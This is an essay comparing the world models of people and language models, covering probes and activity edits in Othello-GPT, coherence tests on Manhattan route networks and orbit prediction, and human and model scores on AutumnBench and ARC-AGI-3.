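If borrowed beliefs rest on a model of other people, researchers can check that model too. In a 2018 study of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections, Mirta Galesic and colleagues asked people how they would vote and how their friends, family and acquaintances would vote. Adding the answers about other people improved predictions of the results, so people must have known a fair amount about the politics of those around them.

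People know much less about strangers. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber asked Americans in 2022 what share of the country supported various climate policies. The true figures were between 66 and 80%, but the average estimates were between 37 and 43%, so a guess of 50% would have been closer.

So the viewer who expects her neighbours to laugh is probably right about them, but she could be badly wrong about the country, which matters when a belief depends on what "everyone" thinks. Alexander is right that social expectations support many beliefs for which people have no worked-out theory, but the experiments don't support his further claim that such people have no world model. These people usually have a thin model of the subject, a fairly good model of the people around them, and a poor model of everybody else.

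### Variation within one person

Nobody has tested the same people on tubes, bicycles, mazes and politics, so there is no single figure for how much one person's accuracy varies. A few studies come close, including Lawson's. Among her participants who cycled rarely or never, 97% had learned to ride a bicycle, yet a large share of them couldn't say where the chain goes. Their model for riding was good enough to keep a bicycle upright, even though a bicycle built from their model of its parts would have been impossible to steer.

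Experts can misunderstand questions closely related to their expertise. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, gave problems about the motion of wheels to undergraduates, bicycle racers and physics teachers. The racers and teachers misunderstood the problems in similar ways to the undergraduates.

People's errors don't seem to come from a single underlying weakness. In a well-known puzzle about Linda, who cares about social justice, most people wrongly rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". Ludwin-Peery, in *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, tested whether people who make large errors of this type on one kind of problem also make them on others. They did for some groups of problems. People who made large errors about Linda also tended to make them about dice, but neither kind of error was associated with errors on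 the physical problems about the cannonball and the sphere. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues on other grounds that the mind has a separate resource for physical prediction, and *When it all falls down* finds that this ability isn't simply spatial skill or working memory.

Achen's warning about noisy questions also applies here, because two unreliable tests will show little correlation even if they measure the same ability. But unreliable tests can't explain why people place a bucket well and draw the same path badly, since that is a difference between averages. The experiments therefore suggest that one person's accuracy varies widely between domains, and can vary about as much within a domain, between what she can do and what she can explain.

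## How accurate the models inside language models are

Researchers have two ways to measure the model inside a language model. They can look for it in the network's internal activity, usually with a probe, or they can give the network tasks and infer from its answers what kind of model it might have. Both methods can mislead. A probe may find information that the network never uses, or miss information that the network encodes in an unexpected form. A network may do a task well without a model, or have a model and still fail because it plans badly. The two methods give conflicting results for some of the most closely studied networks.

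### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours. A list of past moves doesn't show these directly, because a disc can change colour many times.

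Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the other four squares are full from the start). Its training data included no boards or rules, only 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%, so the network wasn't just repeating games it had memorised.

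Another copy of the network was trained on championship games from a set of about 140,000, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. If errors were equally likely at every move, the network would complete a 60-move game without an illegal move only about 4% of the time.

To find out whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complicated probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26% when trained on a network with random settings.

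A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so the researchers also edited the network's activity. Partway through a game, they chose one square and adjusted the activity until the probe gave a different reading for it. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so its predictions must depend on something like the state of each square.

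### Mine and yours

A probe that is itself a neural network may have worked out the board from a list of moves that Othello-GPT merely supplied, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used a linear probe to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white in the same layer.

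The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when

$$m \times t = 1.$$

A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ but not their product, and no weighted sum gives the right colour in all four cases. So if the network stores $m$, a linear probe for black and white will do badly even though the network represents the board.

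Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" by adding a fixed direction to the network's activity, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Anyone who had tried only the linear probe for black and white would have concluded that the network's model of the board was poor. The measured accuracy depends on how the researcher describes the state of the board, as in Miller's objection about the language in which we state a theory. Unlike in Miller's case, Othello-GPT's calculations fit one description better than others, and researchers can find out which by editing the network's activity and seeing how its predictions change.

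A high score for the probe can also flatter the network, because part of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, which anyone can read off the list of moves. It then asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers. For example, if the simple board were right about 87.5% of squares, a probe with 99% accuracy would cover

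$$\frac{0.99 - 0.875}{1 - 0.875} = 0.92$$

of that distance. The actual result for "mine" and "yours" is also 92%. Nearly all the credit for the captures therefore belongs to the network.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features, so the Othello-GPT result doesn't seem to have been due to chance.

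### Rules of thumb beside the board

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing the earliest layer in which the whole board was right with the earliest in which the whole list of legal moves was right. They found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board.

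Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rule such as "an empty square surrounded by the opponent's discs is probably legal" may be good enough without the full board. Yet the board still matters in this phase, because when the researchers edited the network's internal board, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it makes a quick prediction in early layers and corrects it in later ones.

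The network's internal board also seems to come from rules of thumb. In 2024, researchers traced how individual neurons contribute to it. One neuron roughly implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network combines many such rules, but they couldn't rule out a more general method as well.

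A person, by contrast, would play the game through on a board, one move at a time, turning over the trapped discs after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work through sixty moves one after another. There may be no better method available to it than applying many rules at once and taking the result that most of them support.

So a network can use heuristics and still have a model. This network represents the state of the game very accurately, but it seems to work out that state from many local rules rather than one general rule for captures. These rules are less reliable after a player has no legal move and must pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. *How High Is 0.6?* finds that the share of legal predictions then falls from 99.94% to 98.67%.

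### Maps that may already be in the text

Othello-GPT learned a tiny world from a complete record of it. Ordinary language models learn from text about a much larger world, and researchers have looked inside them for maps. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, studied Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the network a name, such as that of a city, and recorded the activity at the last token of the name. They then fitted a linear probe to the latitudes and longitudes by choosing the weights $W$ that minimise

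$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2,$$

where each row of $A$ is the activity for one place and each row of $Y$ gives its coordinates. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the places it trains on without learning anything general. They did the same for dates. They concluded that the networks represent both space and time.

The coordinates can't come from the input, because nothing in the word "Reno" indicates where Reno is, so the network must have learned them in training. This doesn't show how hard they were to learn. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research showing that simple counts of which words occur together already reflect geography, since writers mention Reno with other places in Nevada more often than with places in Norway.

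This doesn't make the network's map any less accurate. An atlas also takes its positions from earlier records and can still be accurate. But some people infer from the map that the network has gone beyond statistics about words to the world behind them, and the probe can't show that if those statistics already contain the map. Better evidence would be that the network's map is more accurate than any map made from simple counts, or that changing a city's position in the network's activity changes its answers about distances, directions and travel times together.

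Tehenan and colleagues looked for something more local, the positions of objects in a scene. They gave the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. But the descriptions state the relation, so the probes would succeed even if the network had merely kept a copy of the word "above".

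The researchers therefore also studied the geometry. If the network has a model of space, "above" and "below" should be opposite directions in its activity, and "left" should be at right angles to both. In a simplified picture with only a few dimensions, this is roughly what they found. In a late layer, each pair of relations was within about 12 degrees of being exactly opposite. In the network's full activity, the results were much less tidy:

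| Pair of relations | Angle from exact opposites, full activity | Angle from exact opposites, simplified picture |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

Two unrelated directions would be 90 degrees from exact opposites, so "in front" and "behind" hardly count as opposites in the full activity. The simplification keeps the directions in which the examples differ most, which should help to remove irrelevant differences between sentences but may also account for some of the neatness. Tehenan and colleagues report that edits along these directions affect the network's predictions, which is more persuasive than the angles. Their definition covers only where objects are, so even a perfect result would be evidence that the network represents the scene, not that it can predict what happens when somebody pulls the table away.

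### Two tests of coherence

Tests of behaviour avoid the question of what a probe has found, but they have to be difficult enough. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that a common test, which checks whether a model's moves are legal, can require very little. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. A program that rates all seven columns equally at every turn contains no information about the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

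Their own tests apply to any world with a limited number of states and definite rules for moving between them. A lift in a building with ten floors is a simple example. It starts on floor 1, and each instruction is "up" or "down". It can't go above floor 10 or below floor 1. Suppose a network learns from lists of these instructions and predicts which ones can come next.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. "Up" and "up, up, down" both leave the lift on floor 2, so the same instructions are possible after both. If the network allows some continuation after one history but not after the other, it fails for that pair.

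The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. On floors 4 and 5, the lift can go either up or down, so the next instruction doesn't reveal the difference. But from floor 4 it can go up six times in a row, and from floor 5 only five times. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are possible from floor 4 but break the rules from floor 5 at the very last step, and let $D$ be the set that the network allows after a history ending on floor 4 but not after one ending on floor 5. The network's recall is

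$$\frac{|B \cap D|}{|B|},$$

the share of the real differences that the network reproduces. Its precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

A network that always allows both instructions treats all histories alike, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for recall. A network that treats every history as unique has the opposite problem. A network has to group the histories by floor to pass both tests.

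One weakness of the tests is that they depend on a threshold. Language models give every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each of its steps a probability above 1%. A step with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another then counts as a difference, although the two probabilities are almost the same. The researchers repeated the tests with other thresholds and other rules for what counts as allowed.

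### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and wrote routes between such points as lists of turns, such as "east, north, north". Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower than usual, and a third from random wandering.

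As navigators, the networks were excellent. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible and ended at the right place, and 97% of the routes from the network that had learned from shortest routes were in fact the shortest. Probes could also read the current intersection from the networks' activity most of the time. The coherence tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
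|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of the low scores may reflect the training routes rather than a faulty world model. A network trained only on efficient routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, but this lowers its recall score. That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks, which still failed the compression test half the time.

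The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their method used the real intersections and assumed that a street was a real one unless the network's directions made this impossible. The result for the network that learned from random routes contained streets that ran east although their label was "north-west", and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the network's. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. The network's errors therefore aren't just slips in reading out a good map. (People who learned the maze with wormholes didn't have a consistent map either.)

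The lack of a consistent map had practical consequences. In a further test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a roadblock, and checked whether the network could still reach the destination:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
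| Shortest with varying traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Quanta Magazine describes this as blocking 1% of the streets, but the 1% is the chance of a forced change at each turn. That makes the result easier to interpret. The shortest routes in the training data have about 38 turns on average. If a single detour were always fatal, the share of successful trips would be about

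$$0.99^{38} \approx 0.68,$$

which is almost exactly what happened. It seems that the network could hardly ever recover from even one unexpected turn. A driver with a mediocre map would usually do better, because she could still see roughly which way to go.

The network trained on random routes recovered from nearly everything, although its implied map was impossible. Those routes had presumably passed through most intersections from every direction and on the way to every part of town. So incoherence on these tests doesn't always ruin performance, and the training data can matter more than the type of network. The two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained show the same pattern. The one trained on random games did well on the coherence tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them and also failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected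 moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on seating puzzles. For three people in three seats, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a coherent system should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 0.53. These systems date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores don't show how later ones would do.

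### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those shapes by a force, which also let him answer questions about falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted where planets would go almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen.

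They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

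The test with many solar systems may be harder than it looks. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit around the same sun, because the stronger pull on the heavier planet has more mass to move. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's path contains almost no information about its mass. Since the force depends on that mass, no predictor could work out the force from the path alone. This objection doesn't apply to the test on our own solar system, where the masses stay the same and the network had examples of the forces. There, the network should at least have learned that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with distance.

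A network also doesn't need to learn Newton's law of gravity if Kepler's laws of planetary motion are enough for its task. In the simulation, every planet moves in a simple regular curve, and a network can predict the curve from its shape. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, examines why the force doesn't emerge. Part of the reason may be how engineers build the network. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work that recovered the law of gravity from orbits by using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

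The same paper includes a new test using Othello. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 at random to every possible board, trained networks to predict these values from a small number of examples, and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same prediction. Learning to play Othello first did not help a transformer (the type of network behind Othello-GPT and most language models) learn this new task. It scored 0.703 with the Othello training and 0.708 with no earlier training. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.624 with the Othello training and 0.843 without it.

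This can be true even though a probe reads the board with 99.6% accuracy, because the probe measures what the network's activity contains, while the new test measures what further learning builds on. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly group boards by which moves are legal next. When they trained a network to output the whole board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. This grouping is enough for predicting the next move but not for playing on, because two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones later, like floors 4 and 5 in the lift.

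### Illegal moves at chess

Many people know about these failures from more casual examples, the most famous of which come from chess. Marcus gives several in his essay from mid-2025. ChatGPT (he doesn't say which version) correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made its queen do so in a game that a reader had sent him. At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tried OpenAI's o3, then a recent model that worked through problems step by step. It tried to capture a knight with a pawn that couldn't move without exposing its own king. Acher also reported forcing o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves in other games, and found that o4-mini, a smaller model of the same generation, couldn't keep to legal moves either. In a game of noughts and crosses played with the letters y and z, xAI's Grok 3 failed to notice that Marcus had won.

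The examples support a conclusion only about the systems tested, which is weaker than Marcus's inference that language models never acquire a proper model of the board. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained a small network on lists of moves to predict legal chess moves well. A general chatbot might do worse because of the games it learns from. The version of Othello-GPT trained on expert games made about 500 times as many illegal predictions as the version trained on random games, because it had far fewer games to learn from and they covered a narrower range of positions. Chatbots learn chess mainly from games between people, mixed with everything else on the internet.

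AI companies have since replaced all of these systems, so whether o3 could keep to the rules in 2025 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Marcus's survey of research is also out of date. He wrote that Othello was the only solid case of a full model inside such a system, and that he knew of no one who had systematically found one elsewhere. But Tehenan and colleagues cite similar findings for networks that learned chess, and there are now the results on places and spatial relations, although those models are far from complete.

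In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested somewhat newer systems on keeping track of a changing scene. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved 6% of puzzles in Sokoban, where a player must push boxes onto marked squares. It reached the goal in 77% of games of FrozenLake, where a player must cross a grid without falling through a hole. The older GPT-4o scored 2% on Sokoban and 58% on FrozenLake. The systems played from pictures, so they could fail by misreading a picture as well as by losing track of the boxes.

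The researchers also gave the systems a perfect copy of the game where they could try moves without consequences. Most systems did slightly worse on average with the copy, although the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some rarely used it, and others misread its results. If a system can fail even with a perfect model available, we can't conclude from failure alone that its own model is bad.

### A poor model or no model

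Quanta Magazine concludes from findings like these that today's systems have no world models, only "bags of heuristics", which are many disconnected rules that may contradict each other. Someone who thinks all models are imperfect can accept all the findings and reply that these systems have poor world models. If both sides look only at how many errors a network makes, they disagree only about whether to call what it has a world model.

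But the two readings predict different patterns of error. If one network wrongly represents the lift's building as having nine floors, it will rule out going up from floor 9 however the lift got there. Suppose another network relies on separate rules, such as "after eight ups in a row, expect a down" and "after a down, two ups are fine". It might rule out going up from floor 9 after one sequence of moves but allow two more ups after another. The two networks could make the same number of errors, but only the first network's errors would all fit a single building.

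The compression test detects this. The network with the nine-floor building passes because it always treats histories that end on the same floor alike, even though its picture of the building is wrong. The scores of 0.05 and 0.10 in Manhattan are therefore evidence against those networks having one inaccurate map. The impossible streets are further evidence, and the five different laws of gravity suggest a similar incoherence. A network with an inaccurate but coherent model of gravity might have the force weaken too slowly with distance, but it should make the same error in every sample.

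The test is less decisive than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a driver with an excellent map would also fail it if she lost track of where she was. Second, a single difference is enough for a failure. If the test compared 50 continuations for each pair of histories, and a network treated each one consistently 98.6% of the time, the network would pass for only about half of the pairs. The network that learned from random routes might therefore have a nearly consistent map despite its score of 0.50, which would help explain why it handles detours so well.

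A more direct test is to change one thing in the model and see what else changes. If a network has a model of Manhattan and a researcher closes a bridge in it, every route over that bridge should change, including routes that nobody mentioned in training. Most of those routes will stay the same if the network has a separate rule for each one. Othello-GPT passes this kind of test, because changing one disc in its internal board changes which nearby moves it treats as legal, even in positions that could never occur in a legal game. The language models in which researchers replaced the head of Apple failed, because their representation of Google stayed the same.

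An edit can also change only some of the answers that should change. Othello-GPT is a mixed case. It builds its representation of the board from local rules and uses it for most of its predictions, but partly bypasses it near the end of a game.

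## Comparing people and language models on one scale

According to a parity argument, if a certain kind of error shows that a machine has no world model, it shows the same about people, who make such errors all the time. For example, people have drawn bicycles that nobody could steer, much as neural networks have given directions through streets that couldn't exist. This argument is behind a joke in Scott Alexander's podcast comedy, in which God defends humanity by citing the resemblance between these errors.

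### What the parity argument proves

People make errors, but most of us are more confident that people have world models than that errors rule them out. We therefore can't require a system to be free of errors before we say it has a world model. A critic who says that a system with a model of the chessboard would never make an illegal move has to explain why a tired club player sometimes moves a knight that was shielding his king from check.

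But a critic can treat an error as evidence instead of proof. Let $M$ be the claim that a player has a model of the board, and let $E$ be an illegal move. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

The same error can reasonably lead to different conclusions about a person and a machine if we were more confident beforehand that the person had a world model. Suppose an illegal move is three times as likely from a player without a world model as from a player with one. If we were 99% sure that a club player had one, the odds fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and we are still 97% sure. If we were undecided about a machine, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and we are only 25% sure that it has one.

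A defender of machines can fairly point out that part of the 99% comes from everything else the club player does well, and that a machine should get the same credit for its successes. But another part comes from his being built like us and having learned the game as we did, which isn't true of a network.

The same mistake can also carry different weight as evidence, depending on its source. Suppose two children write that 7 × 8 is 54. One memorised the wrong answer, and the other slipped while adding up sevens. If we ask again tomorrow, the first will probably write 54 and the second 56. Under the parity argument, the two mistakes count as the same, but we can't tell from a single answer whether they are.

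Checking whether people and machines fail on the same questions is a start. Suppose that a person and a machine each get 80% of a set of questions right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. If the results actually match on 84%, the agreement beyond chance is

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5,$$

or half of what is possible. Even this may mean only that some questions are harder for everybody.

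### Errors in common

"Everything with wings can fly. Penguins have wings. So penguins can fly." The conclusion follows from the premises, but people are inclined to reject the argument because they know that penguins can't fly. Psychologists call this belief bias. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show it too. Both people and models reasoned better when the logic of a problem agreed with what is true or plausible. (Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is no guide to how often current ones make the error.)

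This seems to support the parity argument, but it also suggests that some errors are poor evidence against a world model. Belief bias, for example, is a failure to set knowledge aside. A system can be misled by the fact that penguins don't fly only if it has stored that fact somewhere. A program that checks the form of an argument and knows nothing about birds would never make the mistake.

It's harder to say why the errors agree. People and networks may both use knowledge as a shortcut because it usually works, or the networks may have picked up the bias from text written by biased people. Shared errors aren't enough to show that two systems reason the same way, since a table that stored a child's quiz answers would reproduce all her errors without reasoning as she does.

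In other subjects, people and models make different errors. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a January 2025 study in which Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested language models that could also process images. The models could name the colours of blocks in a stack but struggled to match people's judgements of whether the stack would stand. They also had trouble matching people's reasoning about causes and other minds.

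Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, gives two more examples of a pattern that would be very strange in a person. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, did as well on a hard national mathematics contest as the top 0.1% of American high school students, but couldn't play noughts and crosses successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest and less than 75% on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. We would need the children's scores to know whether they did better, but we would expect a person with a perfect score on the harder contest to get a nearly perfect score on the easier one.

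So the parity argument doesn't establish that machines make people's mistakes, or make them for people's reasons.

### Learning a small world from scratch

People and language models have had very different experience with chess, bicycles and geography. One way to compare them despite this is to put both in a world that neither has seen and test what they learn. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose such a test, called WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The player first explores a world with no score or goal, and can restart it at any time. The player then gets a task in a modified version of that world.

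Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 such worlds. Each is a small grid of coloured squares, usually 16 by 16. Some imitate plant growth or the building of sandcastles, and others resemble games such as Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a recording with part of the grid covered towards the end, and picks which of six pictures belongs under the cover in the last frame.
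- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player has to identify the moment. A late answer gets partial credit and a premature one gets none.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern without restarting.

The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five language models that reason step by step before answering. They later added a sixth, Claude Opus 4.6. The human score was 90.2%, and the models did far worse:

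| Model | All tasks | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

The 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of people's scores on each task, not the average. About 20 people attempted each task, and the researchers chose the 80th percentile because people who do online studies for money vary a lot in how hard they try. On an all-or-nothing task, this gives full marks if as few as five of the 20 succeed. The models had one attempt each.

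This makes a big difference. Suppose that every attempt at every all-or-nothing task has a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least five out of 20 attempts succeed is then about 95%. On this assumption, scoring Opus 4.6 as the researchers scored people would raise its overall score from almost exactly 40% to about 95%. Opus would actually gain less, because the calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and Opus fails some of them every time or nearly every time. People may well have been much better than the models, but the 50-point gap doesn't measure the distance between a typical person and Opus.

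### What the scores measure

A score on AutumnBench also depends on more than the player's model of the world. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the true rules of every world and could run unlimited simulations. It scored below people, whose models were presumably imperfect, on all three types of task. In planning, for example, it searched only a limited number of moves ahead.

A program with no world model, which chose its actions at random for up to 1,000 steps, reached the goal in about 40% of planning tasks on average and always succeeded in nine worlds. None of the five original language models matched its average, though they may have taken fewer steps. The planning scores in particular are a rough guide to what a player has learned, since a player can succeed without a world model or fail despite having a perfect one.

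The players' behaviour during exploration is more informative. Restarts and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. When people restarted, they tended to repeat much of what they had just done, like an experimenter who wants to change one thing at a time, while the models repeated far less.

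Claude's notes from one world show why waiting matters. Claude pressed the right arrow key and a blue square moved left, so it concluded that the controls were reversed. The square also moved left when Claude pressed the up and down keys. Later in the recording, it moved when nobody pressed anything. The square had probably been moving by itself, and Claude could have learned this by doing nothing for a few turns. Claude had confused what follows an action with what the action causes, which is a fault in how it built its world model and a separate matter from how accurate the model was.

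Warrier and colleagues also found that the models often detected that the test contradicted their rules but kept using the old rules. People do this too, but they seem to have done it less in these worlds.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made up of games in which nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels and is played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and used only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall.

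The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. The first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

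When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A machine would get that score if it matched the baseline on the first level of about four of the 55 test games and got no further in any game. According to ARC Prize, people can solve 100% of the games.

This 100% describes a group, and the way the games were selected guaranteed it. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed, sending the rest back for revision. A game that three in ten people can solve would pass this test about 85% of the time, so one person could fail many games in a benchmark that humans as a group solve completely. Many of the games were easier than that, and six or more people solved them. The baseline has a similar bias because it is based only on the people who completed each level.

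By September 2026, the gap had closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for OpenAI's new model. They differ in the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra does better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that its early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol,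 without mentioning that Sol had used the Standard harness.

The Standard harness is the fairer choice for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. It's less obviously fair for comparing a model with a person. The people in ARC Prize's testing centre remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and they would have been at a serious disadvantage if they had forgotten everything between moves except a page of notes. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the conditions people were tested under.

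With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize reports that it had wrongly expected machines to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

### A model that Astra wrote down

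Astra's notes are at least as interesting as its scores. In one game, it recorded the turn number, its coordinates, the direction it was facing (west), and the fact that it was carrying nothing. In another, it listed the lengths of several mechanisms, the position of each one's control, and the order in which to change them. These notes are a model in the old, explicit sense, with a state that Astra updates and rules for changing it. Marcus asked for a persistent record that a system can update, and the notes are a visible example, at least for as long as the game lasts.

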